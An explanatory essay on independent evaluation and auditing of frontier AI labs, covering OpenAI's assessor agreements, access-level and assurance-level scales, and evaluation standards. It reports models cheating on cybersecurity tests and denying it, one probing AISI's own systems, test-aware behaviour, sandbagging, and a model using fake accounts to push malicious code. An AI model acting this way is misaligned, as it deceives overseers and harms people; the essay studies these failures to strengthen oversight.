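Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,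 which he denied.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say that the investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. They also say that many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and repeat the commitment to embed assessors.

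The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the company suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff found that some of them had sent that person disappearing messages. The three say the company never told them in writing which information they had mishandled.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is more accurate. Both could be partly true, since an employee might pass on a real secret because he thought an evaluator needed it. Either way, the dispute is a problem for embedded evaluation, because employees who don't know what they may share will sensibly say less, even when a company sincerely wants them to cooperate. The three researchers warned of this effect in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. A written list of what staff may and may not tell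 evaluators would help, and Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to one. Under it, Anthropic's staff should share information unless it falls into a named category.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "deep access" and lists resources that assessors may receive depending on need, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

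Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their users and developers, has published the most detail. Its team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table gives the terms of all four agreements, mostly as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

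| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Systems | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, outputs from training and tests, and monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected models, alignment tests carried out after training, and their results | Model internals, during training runs |
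| Staff contact | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience |
| Redaction and publication | Two reports; OpenAI can restrict evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Not reported | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |

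Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits it to specified models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises. Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

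Under the unusual rule on conversations, Apollo can't publish what someone tells it on that person's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, Apollo has to establish the fact independently or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects the company from gossip and misunderstanding and makes a refusal visible, much as a public auditor's disclaimer of opinion does. However, readers may not learn what the refusal was about.

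### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics mostly object to the limits on what the assessors can see and whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal Slack messages where employees discuss their work (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something embarrassing would probably not get in touch under that rule.

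OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check Anthropic had presented as one of the main purposes of embedding evaluators. Balesni also described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

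Goodfire raises a different problem because its work for OpenAI resembles contract work more than an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

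OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI is largely right that standards are lacking. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in general, but there are no agreed rules for evaluators who work inside a company. This explains why terms vary between agreements, but not why OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive said. Altman himself made the comparison with an employee, and even without an industry standard it is clear that employees can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. Anthropic gave METR more access a month earlier, when the same standards were lacking.

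The promise to deepen access has slightly more support. Transluce's planned second assessment would cover more models and examine how test results affect release decisions, though so far the two sides only intend to do it. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a broader second study of monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Nathan Calvin, another critic of METR's narrow assignment, considers the four agreements a reasonable first step.

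The November terms are also much better than those of June, when METR could query a model from outside and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its post. Apollo can now examine training data and publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. It is hard to credit the September pledge with all of this improvement, because the Hugging Face incident had put OpenAI under heavy public pressure and the summer pilot had begun before Altman spoke.

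OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord rather than to Altman's pledge. It has done well by the Accord's standard, but the Accord doesn't promise evaluators any access. A company that has made a strong informal promise and a weak formal one can choose which to cite, and OpenAI's choice may indicate which it intends to keep.

### A scale for "appropriate" access

An agreed scale would make it easier to settle whether access is "deep" or "narrow". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed one in January, before any of these pledges, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wanted to give practical content to the EU Code of Practice's call for "appropriate" access, and they divided access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

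Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box evaluators ask the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box evaluators also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and can train it further on data they choose. White-box evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal states as it runs.

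For example, if a hypothetical model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, provided they know which answer to look for. White-box methods can also sometimes reveal abilities or hidden behaviour that questioning misses.

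Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three levels, and match each to one of the standards by which the Code defines "appropriate".

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including checkpoints, reasoning and versions without safety training | Adds further training, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | White-box, with full access to the safety filters |
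| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, the company's assertions about its own tests, and how its safeguards perform | Adds detailed test methods and the settings of the deployed system | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
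| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |
| Standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Even Level 1 was better than common practice. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A company also cannot simply make up for a lack of one part of access with more of another. An evaluator with a week has no time to read thousands of pages of internal reports, and some hidden behaviour is very hard to find by questioning a model, even for someone who knows everything about its training data. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could clearly provide Level 2 today.

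The match with the Code is their own reading, and they note that the Code is open to interpretation. They also worked from public information, so they may have missed access that companies were already giving some evaluators. Still, a company and an evaluator who disagree about what is "appropriate" could use the table to pinpoint their disagreement.

The 2026 arrangements rate unevenly on the scale. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly Level 1 access to the model. Apollo's reported access to the model is also black-box, because questioning checkpoints and reading reasoning both belong to Level 1. But its access to relevant training data goes beyond Level 2 in places, and its four months far exceed 20 working days. Transluce's six weeks were about 30 working days. The summer pilot lasted 16 working days and examined a monitoring system rather than a model, so only the information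 part of the scale really fits.

Goodfire probably has the deepest access to a model, since analysing internals requires at least some white-box tools. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI may therefore have given the most access to Goodfire, the organisation whose work is least like an audit. METR's access to internal tools at Anthropic suggests a high level of access, but it is incomplete because it excludes model architecture.

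The scale covers tests for dangerous abilities but omits most of what people argued about in November. It has no levels for interviewing employees, reading internal messages or publishing results. An evaluator could reach Level 3 on every row and still speak only to people the company had picked. Such levels would not be hard to add. Those for staff contact could run from written answers, through interviews with approved employees, to private conversations with anyone who agrees to talk.

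### Secrets, and ways to share them safely

Developers have real reasons to withhold information. An evaluator given a version of a model that never refuses requests could misuse it or have it stolen. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal something about its size and design. Evaluators who work at several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them, and supervising evaluators takes skilled staff time.

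Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a further reason for redacting METR's November report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable but also very convenient, because it would justify hiding almost any important fact about how a company makes progress.

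Secrecy and safety conflict most directly over model architecture. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned internally about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Much of today's monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, so a design that removed that reasoning would be among the first things an evaluator should know about. Yet architecture is one of the three subjects Anthropic closes to METR. A narrower exclusion might work better. Anthropic could keep the design secret but tell METR whether a new model still reasons in readable text.

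Apollo Research expects evaluators to need more access as models improve. Its *All Governances Papers* argues that a model that recognises a test and can deceive could behave well until the company releases it, and that evaluators need white-box access to detect this.

Several designs let evaluators see more without taking anything away:

- **Access through an interface.** The evaluator runs agreed operations on the model's internals remotely, while the model stays on the developer's servers.
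- **Work on site.** The evaluator uses the company's devices in the company's offices, as METR and Redwood did in the pilot. Accounts can expire automatically, open only the files needed for the job and record what the evaluator looks at.
- **Secure enclaves.** Protected hardware runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model, and neither side sees the other's material.
- **Cryptographic proofs.** The developer proves that a statement about its model or data is true without revealing the model or data.

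Some of these also protect the evaluator, since a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and an arrangement under which Google cannot see an evaluator's questions. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less cumbersome; enclaves, for instance, required all parties to be online at the same time. On-site work and expiring accounts are much more ordinary, and other industries already rely on them.

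None of these designs helps much with interviewing engineers or publishing findings. An evaluator who has seen everything may still be unable to show readers why they should believe its conclusion, and a second reader would help with that more than better cryptography. Anthropic could let another evaluator or a public institute read the evidence it removed from METR's report, under the same confidentiality rules. That reader would publish only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

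## Whether audit standards for frontier AI can be written yet

An evaluator with full access to a model still needs a reliable way to test it. Defenders of broad principles doubt that good enough methods exist yet, so they think detailed audit standards are premature.

That doubt applies only to rules about what to test, how to test it and what conclusions the results support. Rules about the evaluator, such as who pays and who controls the report, do not depend on the science of testing.

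AEF-1 already contains rules about the evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues propose stricter ones. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Such rules are hard to agree on mainly because somebody would lose money or control.

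### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence each audit justifies, without prescribing particular tests. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates, and the later dates assume large investments.

| Level | What auditors examine | Example of a conclusion | What they could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
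| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks or months, mostly by questioning several versions of it; some internal documents and interviews | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months; some model internals, training logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
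| AAL-3, high | Any system, person or decision, for years, with continuous monitoring | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, by several separate teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

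They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so finding skilled people and getting access are probably harder than paying for the audit. Independence requirements also rise with the level, and at AAL-3 the audited company is no longer allowed to pay the auditor.

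The estimated date for AAL-2 has passed. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of internal records, but its reported access to the models is closer to AAL-1.

The scale's main benefit is that it limits what an auditor may claim. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust and learn little about the company beyond the system they tested. A developer that advertised an "independent audit" at this level would have to disclose that it was only AAL-1. Auditors can apply this rule today, whatever the state of the science.

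But the levels mostly measure access and effort. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Access to the model's internals should help them, but detecting sandbagging also depends on techniques that the scale does not supply, so a thorough audit could still rely on a test that doesn't work.

### The international network's guidance

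*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most official attempt to write down an evaluation method. The network is made up of public AI institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing sets of test questions and use software, often another AI model, to grade the answers.

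Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then check that the questions measure it. They should run each question several times, report the uncertainty in the results, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones. They should keep full logs and record the model's version and settings and whether its safeguards were on.

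Evaluators usually have to try different prompts to find out what a model can do, and they should use different questions for this than for the published score. In one of its most precise instructions, the network suggests, as a rule of thumb, two to five questions for initial exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

In a hypothetical case, a model gets half of a certain type of question right whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. If the scores vary independently, the best one will typically be about 59% by luck alone. Publishing that score would overstate the model's ability. With the same prompt and new questions, the model would score around 50%.

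An outsider with the logs could check whether an evaluator had followed this instruction, so at least some rules about the evaluation can already be as exact as an accounting standard. However, the guidance excludes most of the tests that people worried about frontier AI care about:

- tests of agents, which carry out long tasks using tools;
- tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do;
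- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful;
- assessments that need an expert to judge the work.

The network's guidance also does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, so two evaluators could follow every instruction, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The network leaves open which steps an evaluator short of money should keep, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

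The network plans to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network. That is the right priority, because agents broke into Hugging Face's servers this summer. For now, defenders of broad principles are wrong about simple tests of ability but have a good case on agents and propensity.

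### Results that do not carry over

A test is useful to an overseer only if it indicates what the model will do outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, because they have more sources of variation.

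OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that compared some of the company's tests with real use, looking at models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test rather than just the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas one would expect the opposite if they behaved well because they were being tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use.

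If that pattern holds, the scores can help rank models but poorly predict how often a particular model will misbehave. A standard could then require developers to compare a new model with the last one, but a pass mark such as "fewer than one violation in 1,000 tasks" would have little meaning. The study covers one kind of behaviour at one company, which is too little evidence to set a pass mark or to rule one out for good.

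Models can also score well by cheating. When AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, it found that all five had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution in a test for dangerous abilities, but cheating is itself a failure when the test is whether a model follows rules.

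Evaluations still have value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that they are among the best evidence available on safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

### Models that suspect a test

In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AISI, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every such evaluation.

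The 96% does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so almost everywhere, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use, and good behaviour in tests would be more reassuring.

A model's output is also an incomplete record of whether it suspects it is being tested. Earlier AISI testing of Claude Opus 4.6, cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, found that the model could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Under the international network's guidance, evaluators report the suspicion that a model expresses, which is sensible but could leave out most of the problem. The network acknowledges that a model may be suspicious without saying so, and that how to measure unexpressed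 suspicion is an open research question.

Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness by examining the model's internals. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

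Better tests can help for a while. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described test settings that the models of the time could not reliably tell from real deployment. But OpenAI warns that settings realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, finds that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is the best evidence for the view that prescribing a method is premature, since a standard that required the April settings might already be out of date.

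Experts also disagree about what test results mean. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations have opposite implications for safety, and requiring the test in a standard would not settle which is correct.

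AISI's investigation of the incident suggests a two-part rule for interpreting a model's behaviour, which auditors could apply now. In reruns, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe nothing is real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

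### False comfort from an independent evaluator

Independence removes one motive for auditors to reach a wrong conclusion, but it does not improve the test they use. It can make a bad test more misleading, because readers tend to trust a clean report from an outsider more than one from the company's own staff.

Suppose that one in five new models has a certain dangerous ability, and that evaluators never report it where it is absent. A good test finds the ability in 90% of the models that have it, and a poor test in only 20%. A clean result on the good test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%, while a clean result on the poor test lowers it only to about 17%. Both evaluators may honestly write the same sentence, that they found no evidence of the ability, but a reader who mistakes the poor test for the good one will underestimate the danger about sevenfold.

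An accurate audit can still mislead the public if people treat a finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the public version of a model while staff use a more powerful one with fewer restrictions. The company might give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Its public service might be well protected while thieves can reach the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run a copy without any safeguards.

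### Disclosure before prescription

Advocates of standards can accept all this and still argue that it's not too early to write some, because a standard can require evaluators to disclose their methods and limits before anyone knows which method is best. According to AISI's summary, two members of the international network have made similar arguments. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, and France's wants evaluators to state their limitations in every report.

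Drawing on the weaknesses above, such a standard could require each report to state:

- which version of the system the evaluator tested, and whether the public or the company's staff use the same one;
- how long the work took, what access the evaluator requested and what the developer refused;
- how many prompts and settings the evaluator tried before the final test;
- how often the evaluator detected cheating or suspicion of a test, and how the model's behaviour differed when it did;
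- which systems and risks the evaluator did not examine.

None of these items requires agreement on the right test, and evaluators already disclose some of them voluntarily. AISI reported that two Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested affected the results. NPR reports that SecureBio used AEF-1 to disclose that OpenAI gave it four business days with the Astra model after agreeing to five. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can therefore take the short testing time into account when they assess SecureBio's findings.

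Canada's institute would let evaluators withhold hazardous material, such as biological test questions, and techniques for defeating safeguards. Published test questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score too well. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of the AI market in which keeping tests private made scores a better guide to users' satisfaction on most tests but a worse one on a few. It presents this as a hypothesis to investigate. A workable compromise is to publish the method and show the questions only to a second evaluator.

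The bigger weakness of disclosure is that it only helps if somebody acts on it. Reporting the limit did not get SecureBio the other 16 days. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty would change this. Evaluators also cannot disclose limits they don't know about, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

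A disclosure rule can have consequences without prescribing a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Similarly, a regulator could refuse to count a four-day test as an external evaluation. On present evidence, disclosure with such consequences is the better starting point for tests of agents and propensity, while the guidance on simple tests of ability is ready to become a requirement.

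### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the evidence that would settle the disagreement is fairly easy to collect. Two teams could follow the same written method on the same model without seeing each other's results. If they regularly reached different conclusions, the method would not be ready to become a rule. Developers could also train a few models with a hidden flaw, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many each evaluator found. This would give readers the detection rate they need to interpret a clean report, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

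It is harder to tell whether a method keeps working. Companies would have to compare test results with behaviour in real use over several generations of models, as OpenAI has begun to do, and let outsiders check the comparison. If a test predicted the behaviour of three successive models, it would be hard to call a standard based on it premature. If its predictions failed with each new release, defenders of broad principles would be right about that test, and the standard should be limited to disclosure.

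Disclosure should be tested separately. If evaluators reported for a year how short their visits were and which requests developers refused, and developers still gave them no more time or access, the case for setting legal minimums would be much stronger, even if the science remained unsettled.

New drafts may come out before much of this evidence is available. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Inc. Russia's report on a letter from AISI's leaders to the prime minister describes voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management. These cover what companies track and disclose more than how to test a model, so Britain also seems to be starting with disclosure.
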